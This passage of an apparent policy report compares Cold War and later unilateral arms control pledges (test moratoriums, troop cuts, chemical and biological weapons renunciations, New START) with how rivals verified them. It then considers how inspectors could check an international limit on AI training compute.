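The last Soviet test took place on 24 October 1990. A year later Gorbachev declared another moratorium, and this time others followed. France paused in April 1992. That autumn the US Congress imposed a nine-month halt, which President Clinton later extended. Britain had been using the American site in Nevada, so it had to stop too. China kept testing until July 1996, and France broke its pause with six tests in 1995 and 1996.

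Negotiations on a complete ban opened in Geneva in 1994, in a conference that could act only by consensus. They ended without consensus on 9 August 1996, mainly because India objected. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the treaty then went by an unusual route to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September.

The testing halts made negotiating easier, but the Cold War had also ended, and the nuclear powers had less need for new warheads. To get other countries to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995, they promised to complete a test ban by 1996.

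The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, and its verification is far more ambitious than that of the 1963 treaty. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing to implement it, described the system to Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, an interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. More than 90% of the planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories are ready. They can detect a 500-ton explosion anywhere in the world, which is about a thirtieth of the force of the Hiroshima bomb and half the size the designers originally aimed to detect. Floyd acknowledged that no such network will ever detect explosions with a force close to zero. For smaller explosions, the treaty provides for consultations and, if these don't settle the matter, on-site inspections. At the time of the interview, about 250 experts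 from more than 60 countries were rehearsing an inspection in Namibia.

Nobody can carry out a real inspection under the treaty, because it is not in force. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a short guide to the treaty, lists 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. But the treaty can enter into force only when 44 named countries have all ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

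The major powers' restraint therefore still rests largely on promises that each can withdraw. In October 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy conducts nuclear tests, and that some people thought he meant testing missiles and other delivery systems. Russia has said it will refrain from testing as long as the United States does, and its envoy in Vienna warned that it would respond to an American test, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*.

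*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Tests of that size could be too small for the monitoring network to detect reliably. The evidence for the alleged 2020 test was a magnitude 2.75 seismic event, which a station in Kazakhstan recorded from about 450 miles away. An American official saw very little chance that it was anything but an explosion, but independent experts did not immediately agree, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China denies the accusation, and no other government had confirmed it when PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) appeared later that month.

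American officials say that China muffled the explosion by decoupling, the technique that worried Herter's colleagues in 1959. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States has since set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise such a test. The station in Kazakhstan is part of the treaty's network, according to American officials cited by Liang, Kimball and Flatoff in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. One signatory therefore has grounds for suspicion based on the network's data, but the inspections that might settle the matter remain unavailable.

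### Soviet troop cuts and the conventional forces treaty

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, roughly a tenth, within two years, without waiting for the East–West talks in Vienna. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband. So would the river-crossing and assault-landing units that an army needs to invade its neighbours. The cuts would remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft from Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union.

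NATO had long feared a sudden attack by the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. By NATO's count that November, the Pact had about 51,500 tanks in Europe and NATO about 16,400. NATO wanted the side with more to cut more. In his pledge, Gorbachev publicly accepted this, and he began to act on it. The pledge was also fairly safe, since by the same count the Pact would still have two and a half times as many tanks as NATO after the cuts.

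Western governments could check much of this themselves. Satellites could photograph bases and rail yards, and Soviet officers invited foreign journalists to watch tanks leave Hungary in April 1989. It was harder to tell what happened to the equipment afterwards, or to count half a million discharged soldiers.

The Soviet Union's allies announced cuts of their own. NATO did not match Gorbachev's pledge with a unilateral cut. President George H. W. Bush responded in May 1989 through the negotiations, where the United States would get something in return. He offered to include aircraft and helicopters, which NATO had resisted, and proposed equal ceilings on American and Soviet troops in Europe.

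Those negotiations had opened in March. Earlier talks, begun in 1973, had failed partly because the two alliances could not agree on how many soldiers the East had. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which twenty-two countries signed on 19 November 1990, limited equipment instead, because inspectors can count tanks more easily than people. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. To meet the tank limit, the Pact had to give up about three times as many tanks as Gorbachev had pledged.

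The parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe exchanged detailed lists of their equipment and where they kept it. Inspectors could visit the declared sites at short notice and watch surplus weapons being destroyed. They could also ask to search other areas, though the host country could refuse. The parties destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons in the first few years.

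Before signing, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Ural Mountains, where the treaty did not apply. The move broke no rule, but it alarmed Western governments and delayed ratification. In June 1991 Moscow made a political pledge to destroy or convert 14,500 of those weapons as well, and the treaty survived.

Gorbachev's speech was only one cause of the troop reductions and the conventional forces treaty that followed. The Soviet economy could not support such a large army, and he already wanted to shrink it. The breakthrough on inspection came before the pledge, when the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors at military exercises in 1986 and at missile sites under a 1987 treaty. After Eastern Europe's communist governments fell in 1989, Hungary and Czechoslovakia asked all Soviet troops to leave. NATO would probably have got large reductions without the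 speech, though perhaps later and with less confidence in Soviet intentions. Russia suspended its participation in the conventional forces treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and the NATO members then suspended theirs.

### The American renunciation of chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them. Many, including the United States, reserved the right to reply in kind to a chemical attack. By the late 1980s diplomats in Geneva had drafted much of a convention to abolish the weapons.

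American policy was one of the remaining obstacles. The United States wanted to keep its right of retaliation, and to keep about 2% of its stock until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined. It argued that a complete ban would leave it exposed to a country that stayed out. Other governments objected that this would divide the parties into those with chemical weapons and those without, and that a country might stay out because others were keeping theirs.

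On 13 May 1991 President Bush dropped both demands. He pledged that once the convention came into force, the United States would renounce chemical weapons for any purpose, including retaliation, and would destroy its whole stock within ten years. He also called on the negotiators to finish within twelve months.

Other countries did not need to trust Bush much, because his main concession was a change in what the United States would accept in the treaty text, and they could check that by reading the next draft. If he had changed his mind, they would have known before giving anything up. A promise to stop doing something in secret laboratories could not be checked this way.

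The Soviet Union had already declared in 1987 that it had stopped producing chemical weapons, and in 1990 it had agreed with the United States that both would destroy most of their stocks, so it did not need to match the announcement with a separate pledge. This time, reciprocating meant agreeing to the treaty text, which negotiators finished in September 1992, a few months later than Bush had hoped. In January 1993, 130 countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention.

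As vice-president in 1984, Bush had presented an American proposal to verify a chemical weapons ban through inspections at short notice almost anywhere. The Soviet Union rejected it until 1987, when it accepted the principle. American officials then began to worry about what inspectors might see at secret sites that had nothing to do with chemical weapons. In July 1991, two months after the renunciation, the United States backed a weaker version. The convention lets inspectors watch the destruction of stocks and visit chemical plants. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site, although the host may shield unrelated secrets. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

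The United States was giving up little. Congress had ordered the destruction of the old chemical weapons stockpile in 1985, and the American-led coalition had just defeated Iraq without using such weapons. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s had given many governments a reason to want a ban. Bush's announcement probably sped up an agreement that was already likely.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stock only in 2023, sixteen years later than Bush had promised. Inspectors could see how far behind it was, but undeclared weapons are harder to detect. Russia completed the destruction of its declared stock in 2017, and the following year Britain accused it of using a nerve agent in an attempted murder in Salisbury.

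### What the three histories have in common

In the successful episodes, diplomats were already negotiating or had long been discussing a similar treaty, so a pledge could address a specific obstacle to agreement. Bush gave up two American demands, and Gorbachev began to remove the surplus of tanks that NATO feared. Kennedy's pledge fits this pattern less well, because the main obstacle in 1963 was inspection, a problem the negotiators avoided by allowing underground tests.

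The pledges also required little sacrifice. Kennedy continued an existing practice, Gorbachev kept a large lead in tanks, and Bush gave up weapons that the United States hardly wanted. The theory of costly signals holds that a pledge reveals a state's intentions only if it requires a sacrifice that an insincere state would not make, so these pledges should have revealed little to a rival. They seem to have worked mainly by making an agreement politically easier or by settling a disputed term.

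None of these pledges by itself persuaded a reluctant government to admit inspectors. In 1963 the parties did without inspectors, and by 1988 Gorbachev had already accepted them. The closest to an exception came in 1986, when a moratorium helped get foreign seismometers onto Soviet soil, but private scientists installed them and the United States never joined the moratorium.

The cases in this section were chosen because verified treaties followed, so they cannot show how often pledges lead to such treaties. Estimating that rate would also require counting the pledges that rivals ignored, exploited, or matched without agreeing to verification. Even in nuclear testing, the 1958 and 1985 moratoriums both ended with the Soviet Union testing again.

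## Arms control pledges that did not produce verification

Rivals ignored some unilateral pledges. They matched others, and in one case signed a treaty, but neither side gained the right to inspect the other.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced germ warfare on behalf of the United States without asking for anything in return. He limited American research to defences such as vaccines and asked the Defense Department how to dispose of the existing weapons (Nixon, 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*).

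*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, shows that American officials had a low opinion of biological weapons. Scientific advisers had found that germs acted slowly, stored poorly and behaved unpredictably in the field. The National Security Council saw little value in them for retaliation. Officials also worried that other countries could easily acquire them, and Nixon faced criticism at home and abroad for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

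Nixon's administration hoped that his renunciation of biological weapons would persuade the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, according to the U.S. State Department's official history. It later contributed to a new treaty. On the day he announced it, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) told officials to stop speaking of "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two separately. Britain had already proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, but the Soviet Union insisted on one treaty covering both kinds. American diplomats noticed the Soviet position softening in August 1970, and a year later the two superpowers submitted identical drafts of a separate ban. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

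Within two and a half years of the unconditional pledge, the rival had changed its policy and a treaty had followed. But the treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation. Bidgood and Revill recount that the superpowers weakened the British draft and seem to have used the talks as a step toward negotiations on nuclear weapons, which mattered more to them.

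After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that worked on diseases including plague, anthrax and smallpox. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until 1989, when the director of one of the institutes defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

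A satellite could not have exposed a secret biological weapons program, because the fermenters that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a dangerous quantity fits in an ordinary building. If the chance of detection is close to zero, a state will keep its promise only if it sees almost nothing to gain by breaking it. The United States had decided that it had almost nothing to gain from its own biological weapons, but this gave it no reason to think that the Soviet Union had decided the same.

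The United States kept its pledge but also had trouble proving it. It began destroying its stocks in 1971, with plenty of publicity, and the Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit a converted facility. Bidgood and Revill cite a later interview in which Sergei Rogov, who directed a Moscow institute on American affairs, said that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever they did. Some Russian researchers still claim that American work on these weapons continued after 1969.

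Destroying a weapons stockpile in public shows that the stockpile is gone, but it gives no evidence about a laboratory that nobody has visited. Deleting an AI model in front of witnesses would have the same weakness, because they could not rule out another copy.

From 1995, governments tried to add verification by negotiating a protocol with declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defensive research. This is a severe case of the transparency trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

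### The tactical nuclear cuts of 1991

Reciprocation was much quicker in the autumn of 1991. That August, hardliners detained Gorbachev for three days in a failed coup, and US officials began to worry about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. No treaty limited tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range arms meant for use on the battlefield or at sea.

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines and withdraw those assigned to land-based naval aircraft. He invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not make the US steps conditional on its response. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, the only parts that needed Soviet agreement were a proposed dialogue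 and a proposed treaty on long-range missiles, which became START II.

Gorbachev replied eight days later that the Soviet Union would eliminate its nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles. It would also put naval and air-defence warheads into central storage and destroy some of them. Many senior Soviet officials doubted that the American offer was genuine, but the expected savings, which one Soviet official put at about 11 billion roubles, may have helped to persuade them. Bush and Yeltsin announced further steps in January 1992.

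The pledges led to large cuts. According to Koch, the American nuclear stockpile fell by 50% between 1990 and 1994, though she considers the extent of Soviet and Russian implementation uncertain. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, described the outcome as a new arms control regime, in which all tactical warheads except some for aircraft were put in storage or due to be eliminated.

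Neither side had agreed to any monitoring, and the two countries did not even share standards for carrying out the cuts (Carnegie Endowment, 2000). *Offense, Defense, and Unilateralism in Strategic Arms Control* (Arms Control Association, 2001) describes the consequences. The American navy essentially gave up tactical nuclear weapons, but Russian captains kept training their crews to handle them. Russian officials explained that only a legally binding treaty could change their navy's regulations. They admitted that the training made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the weapons had really left the ships.

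In January 2001 American newspapers reported that Russia was moving tactical nuclear weapons into Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Poland asked for international inspections. The US State Department answered that it inspected nuclear storage sites only where an arms control agreement provided for it, and none covered these weapons.

In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely kept its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the 1991 measures had been goodwill gestures, not obligations. Under the International Court of Justice's reasoning in the French nuclear testing case, whether they were binding would depend on what Gorbachev and Yeltsin had intended, but nobody has asked a court to decide. Russia went further in 2023, announcing that it was stationing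 tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, from which it had removed them after the Soviet collapse.

A treaty might have prevented some of this, and there were chances to negotiate one. The Acronym Institute says that the Soviet Union was about to propose formal talks when Bush "stole" the initiative. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) says that Moscow proposed talks on a binding and verifiable treaty, but that Washington was not prepared to negotiate.

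Even so, Bush was probably right to hurry. The START treaty on long-range weapons had taken about a decade to negotiate, and the Soviet Union broke up within three months of his speech. Waiting for an inspection system could have left thousands of small warheads scattered across several new countries. The failure to add verification after the emergency had passed is harder to defend. By then each side had most of what it wanted, so it had less reason to open its storage sites to get the rest.

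Some leaders have made unilateral offers precisely to avoid inspection. The Arms Control Association article quotes Khrushchev, who suggested to the American negotiator Harold Stassen that the Soviet Union might simply disarm a million men. He said he wanted to do it, "but we are not ready to have controllers in our bedrooms". By 2001 the positions had reversed. Russia wanted a binding document and monitoring for the next round of nuclear cuts, while the George W. Bush administration preferred to act alone and keep the freedom to rebuild. A rival that receives such a pledge should therefore ask whether the state making it would also accept inspection. If not, the pledge may be meant to replace an agreement.

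### Halts that took the place of a treaty

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, known as fissile material. The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and plutonium in 1988, and in 1992 it announced that it would produce no more. Russia, Britain and France had made similar declarations by 1996. Outside experts think that China stopped around 1990, but it has never formally promised not to resume. India, Pakistan and North Korea have continued to produce fissile material.

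Parts of these halts are easy to observe. A closed plutonium reactor gives off no heat, and France invited foreign diplomats and experts to see its production plants being dismantled. A halt to uranium enrichment for weapons is harder to observe, because countries can keep running their enrichment plants to fuel power stations and naval reactors.

The UN General Assembly called in 1993 for a verified ban on producing fissile material for weapons. Two years later the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which acts only by consensus, agreed on a mandate to negotiate one, but there is still no treaty. Pakistan has been the main obstacle since 2009, chiefly because it objects that a ban on new production would let India keep a larger stockpile. The older nuclear powers could easily pledge to stop production once they had more material than they needed, but their pledge could not win over a country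 that would be left with a smaller stockpile than its rival.

Nuclear testing in South Asia has followed a similar course. India and Pakistan each declared a moratorium after their 1998 tests, and both have kept to it through repeated crises, but in more than 25 years the moratoria have not led to a negotiated agreement. Rabia Akhtar, in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, values such steps for buying time and making a rival somewhat more predictable, but warns against assuming that they lead to negotiated agreements.

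### The anti-satellite pledge

In November 2021 Russia fired a missile at one of its own defunct satellites, producing more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The following April the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of this kind. UN General Assembly resolution 77/41, passed in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions, called on all countries to make the same pledge. By the end of 2023, 37 countries had done so, including every member of the European Union.

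A violation of the US pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests would be easy to detect, because many countries' radars would pick up the debris. Yet only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed a satellite with a missile, and the last three have not made the same pledge. Russia and China also voted against the UN resolution calling for it.

Sarah Erickson reports in the same annex that 54 companies in 17 countries have since endorsed the commitment, and that in 2025 Italy suggested considering a legally binding version. But the General Assembly has passed only one resolution on the American pledge, while Russia has reintroduced its own proposal, a promise not to be the first to place weapons in space, every year since 2014. When the study appeared in 2026, the other major space powers had still not reciprocated.

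Tong Zhao, another contributor, attributes this partly to who proposed the pledge. He thinks Moscow and Beijing now resist a sensible measure more if Washington proposes it, and he recommends letting countries outside the rival blocs take the lead. This is consistent with the experiment in which players nearly always followed a fair suggestion from outside the game. Another possible explanation is that the pledge gave Russia and China little. The United States had already shown in 2008 that it could shoot down a satellite, and the pledge leaves it free to develop other anti-satellite weapons and to test the kind it used then without hitting anything.

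Better verification would not help much here, because the holdouts can already see that the United States is complying and do not want to make the same promise.

### Russia's missile moratorium

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States announced its withdrawal in February 2019. The next day President Putin said Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there.

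NATO dismissed Russia's proposed moratorium because it held that Russia had already deployed a missile of the kind it covered, the 9M729. The United States said the missile had flown well beyond 500 kilometres, which Russia denied. A government that accepted the moratorium would have had to either accept Russia's account or agree not to deploy a type of missile it believed Russia had already deployed.

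Russia made some effort to persuade its critics. In January 2019 its defence ministry displayed the 9M729 missile to foreign officials, but most NATO governments ignored the event, and a static display could not show the missile's range. In October 2020 Putin offered to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia and proposed mutual inspections. The United States showed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In August 2025 Russia declared the moratorium over.

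Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher in Moscow, argues in the annex that the moratorium somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe even though it failed. By his account, Russia deployed no such missiles on a meaningful scale between 2019 and mid-2025, which conflicts with NATO's view of the 9M729. He also mentions a rival explanation, that Russia lacked the industrial capacity to build more. Even an accurate count of missiles could not have shown whether the moratorium or a lack of capacity kept the number low. The same uncertainty would apply to a pledge by an AI developer that was short of chips.

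The offer of inspections deserved a better response than it got. Visits could at least have established where the 9M729 was and was not. But by 2020 the two sides disagreed about whether Russia had broken the previous treaty, and a government that believes it was just cheated is reluctant to enter a new arrangement with the same partner.

### The offer to keep New START's limits

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026) reports that the parties checked on each other by exchanging more than 25,000 notifications about the movement of their weapons and sending inspectors to missile, bomber and submarine bases.

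This system had largely stopped working before the treaty expired, as The Independent's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires* recounts. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while NATO sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He promised to respect the limits anyway, so the verified agreement turned back into something close to a pair of pledges.

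In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The pledge would not have brought inspectors back. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads on a missile.

President Trump made no formal response, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. He wanted a better deal that included China, which refuses to negotiate because it has an estimated 600 warheads, compared with about 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. When New START expired on 5 February 2026, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and proposed that experts work on a new treaty. Russia declared that neither side was any longer bound.

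The limits did not collapse at once. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. In March, Stefanovich thought both still seemed to be observing the limits informally. But adding warheads takes time, so a few months without a buildup are weak evidence of restraint. Experts told Reuters that each side could deploy hundreds more within a couple of years.

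The talks produced little. On 5 August, six months after the expiry, Chernenko reported in Kommersant that Washington had declined dialogue under current conditions. A source told the newspaper that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

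Xi's statement before the meeting was slightly hopeful because it left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. But Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese would stop their build-up only if he gave up 2,000 weapons, which he said would be hard. If his account is right, China has not dropped the condition.

### What comparative studies have found

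Individual cases are easy to explain after the fact, so several researchers have compared successes with failures. William Rose examined six American initiatives, some of which succeeded, in *U.S. Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives: When Do They Work?* (1988). He looked at how the bargaining went, what the other side stood to gain or lose by reciprocating, and conditions at home and abroad, especially in the Soviet Union. He returned to the subject in *Single-Shot, Conditional Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives* (1992), whose title refers to a single conditional offer rather than a series of steps like Osgood's.

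Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium came closer to Osgood's advice, since he kept extending it while the United States went on testing. Richard Bitzinger asked in a 1994 article whether arms control had succeeded because of Gorbachev's unilateral actions or in spite of them. Bidgood and Revill quote two favourable answers. Alan Collins believed that Soviet persistence had begun to break down Western suspicion. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, who studied reciprocity among the United States, the Soviet Union and China, credited the moratorium with improving the Soviet image among the American public, allied governments and "a few Reagan administration officials".

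Convincing a few officials is not the same as convincing a government. The moratorium could still have worked more slowly, if voters and allies later made it easier for the White House to negotiate. Public opinion has less influence on governments that do not answer to voters, so an American pledge aimed at Beijing could not rely on the same effect.

Bidgood and Revill compare the biological renunciation of 1969, the test moratorium of 1985 and the nuclear cuts of 1991. They acknowledge that three cases do not support general conclusions, but their practical advice includes discussing a pledge privately with the rival before announcing it. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan only a day before he went public in 1985, and American officials dismissed the moratorium as grandstanding. In 1991, by contrast, Bush had an envoy brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him.

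The advice is sensible, but the contrast doesn't support it very well. Koch says Moscow learned of Bush's plan just hours before the announcement, so Gorbachev had less warning than Reagan. Bush's personal call may have helped, but by 1991 he and Gorbachev also knew each other well and had recently cooperated against Iraq. Bidgood and Revill concede that they cannot separate these influences. They have better support for their finding that some trust must already exist before a rival reads a pledge correctly.

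They also recommend pledges that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. The cases support hard-to-reverse pledges more than they support sacrifice. The weapons given up in 1969 had little military use, and the 1991 cuts saved both sides money. But destroying weapons is harder to undo than pausing tests, and the Reagan administration objected to the moratorium partly because it would be easy to reverse.

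Most importantly for AI, Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral initiatives may do better when weapons development has levelled off. In 1985 the Soviet Union was completing a round of modernisation, while the United States was developing new weapons that it wanted to test. By 1991 both countries had finished modernising their long-range nuclear forces. If Bidgood and Revill are right, a pledge to slow down AI comes at a bad time, because the technology is improving quickly and no leading developer thinks its work is finished.

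*Finishing START and Achieving Unilateral Reductions* (Baglione, 1997) puts more weight on leadership and rejects explanations of the 1991 cuts that rest on Soviet decline or domestic politics alone. A different president or general secretary might have let the opportunity pass. But a pledge that depends so heavily on two people is fragile, and Gorbachev left office within three months of his pledge.

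The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Strategic Nuclear Weapons* compares the same cuts with formal treaties. A treaty helps each side understand and predict changes in the other's forces, but it requires the Senate's consent. Informal measures don't, which makes them attractive to a president who wants to act quickly but also leaves the next president freer to abandon them.

### The cases side by side

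The table covers the pledges in this and the preceding section. Treaty inspections began in only two of the twelve cases, conventional forces and chemical weapons. The table leaves out many lesser-known pledges, so two in twelve is not an estimate of how often such pledges lead to inspections.

Ease of observation did not by itself lead to verification. Rivals could already see atmospheric nuclear tests and anti-satellite tests, so they had little need for inspectors. Inspectors checking for biological weapons would have needed access to ordinary laboratories all over the country. Tanks and chemical stocks fell in between, since inspectors could keep track of them but rivals could not do so from outside.

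| Pledge | What rivals could observe | Reciprocation | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, American and British test halts, 1958 | Atmospheric tests, but not all underground ones | Yes, for almost three years | None agreed | Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 |
| American halt to atmospheric tests, 1963 | Nearly all such tests | Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty | Each state's own instruments | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 |
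| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Destruction of known stocks, but not secret work | Soviet Union signed a treaty, then violated it | None | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Most tests | United States refused | Seismic stations run by private scientists | Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987 |
| Soviet troop and tank cuts, 1988 | Withdrawals, but not everything that followed | NATO responded through negotiations | Inspections | Conventional forces treaty, 1990; Russia withdrew in 2023 |
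| American renunciation of chemical weapons, 1991 | The change in the American negotiating position | Others agreed on the treaty text | Inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |
| American tactical nuclear cuts, 1991 | Some withdrawals, but not what remained in storage | Soviet Union responded in eight days | None | Deep cuts, with doubts about Russian compliance |
| Test halts of the early 1990s | All but very small tests | All five major nuclear powers by 1996 | Monitoring network, but no inspections yet | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996, not in force |
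| Halts in producing fissile material, 1992–96 | Closed reactors, but not the purpose of enrichment | Four countries made declarations | None agreed | No treaty |
| Russian missile moratorium, 2019 | Disputed | NATO refused | Russia offered inspections | Russia ended it in 2025 |
| American anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Nearly all such tests | Allies and others, but not Russia, China or India | Each state's own instruments | UN resolution, but no treaty |
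| Russian offer to keep New START's limits, 2025 | Missiles and bombers, but not the number of warheads | No formal American response | None | Treaty expired in February 2026 |

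## Technical studies of what a rival could check

Inspectors can count AI chips much as they once counted tanks, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that even someone standing beside a computer would learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

Two studies from July 2025 examine verification in detail. One of them, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper without formal peer review, divides the problem into four questions: whether the declared computing took place as described, whether it obeyed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether there are undeclared data centres. A cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering. If inspectors would catch a violation 90% of the time on three questions but only 30% on the fourth, their chance of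 catching a careful cheat is about 30%.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. They assumed difficult conditions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites and that militaries use AI for secret work. Their estimate mainly covers engineering, and governments might still refuse to pay for the equipment or let it in.

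### A limit on training compute

Suppose a state promises not to train any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that make up training. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ of these a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 1,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days.

A rival might notice a developer's chip purchases, construction work and electricity use from outside. But 1,000 H100s draw only about 0.7 megawatts, not counting cooling, which would hardly stand out in an industrial area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Releasing the model would provide another clue, but the developer could keep it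 private.

With access to the data centre, inspectors could learn much more. One of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe has four steps:

1. The developer declares its chips and what it ran on them, and submits the training code, the data and intermediate versions of the model under safeguards against theft.
2. Inspectors choose random stretches of the training and rerun them on computers they trust. The results should roughly match the declared ones.
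3. Power meters or other sensors on the developer's chips show approximately how much computing the chips did in total.
4. Inspectors compare this total with what the declared jobs required. A large gap suggests an undeclared job.

If a developer had faked 5% of the declared training, a check that reran 60 randomly chosen segments would include a faked one about 95% of the time. However, a developer might be able to construct false records that pass a rerun, and researchers have not fully solved this problem.

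Measurement error could also hide a training run. In a month, 10,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, so a 10% error would be enough to hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. With 100,000 chips, a 1% error would be enough. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors suit agreements that can tolerate large margins of error, and a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP leaves very little margin in a big data centre.

Inspectors could instead tap the cables between chips and check whether the traffic fits the declared job. This could reveal more than power readings, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware that connects the chips, and encrypted traffic would be useless to inspectors without the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records only the data entering and leaving a data centre, though the design is still schematic.

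Chips could also keep signed records of the computations they run. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this, because in 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant security technology, which Intel and AMD both make. The table gives Baker and colleagues' assessment of each method.

| Method | Readiness | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Some chips have them, but attackers could probably defeat them | Replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion |
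| Taps on the cables between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware | Possibly one device per chip |
| Sensors and reruns | Technical problems remain | Possibly one sensor per chip, plus trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable at short notice | Cheap, but cheats may be few and loyal |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Needs no consent, but third parties cannot easily confirm the findings |

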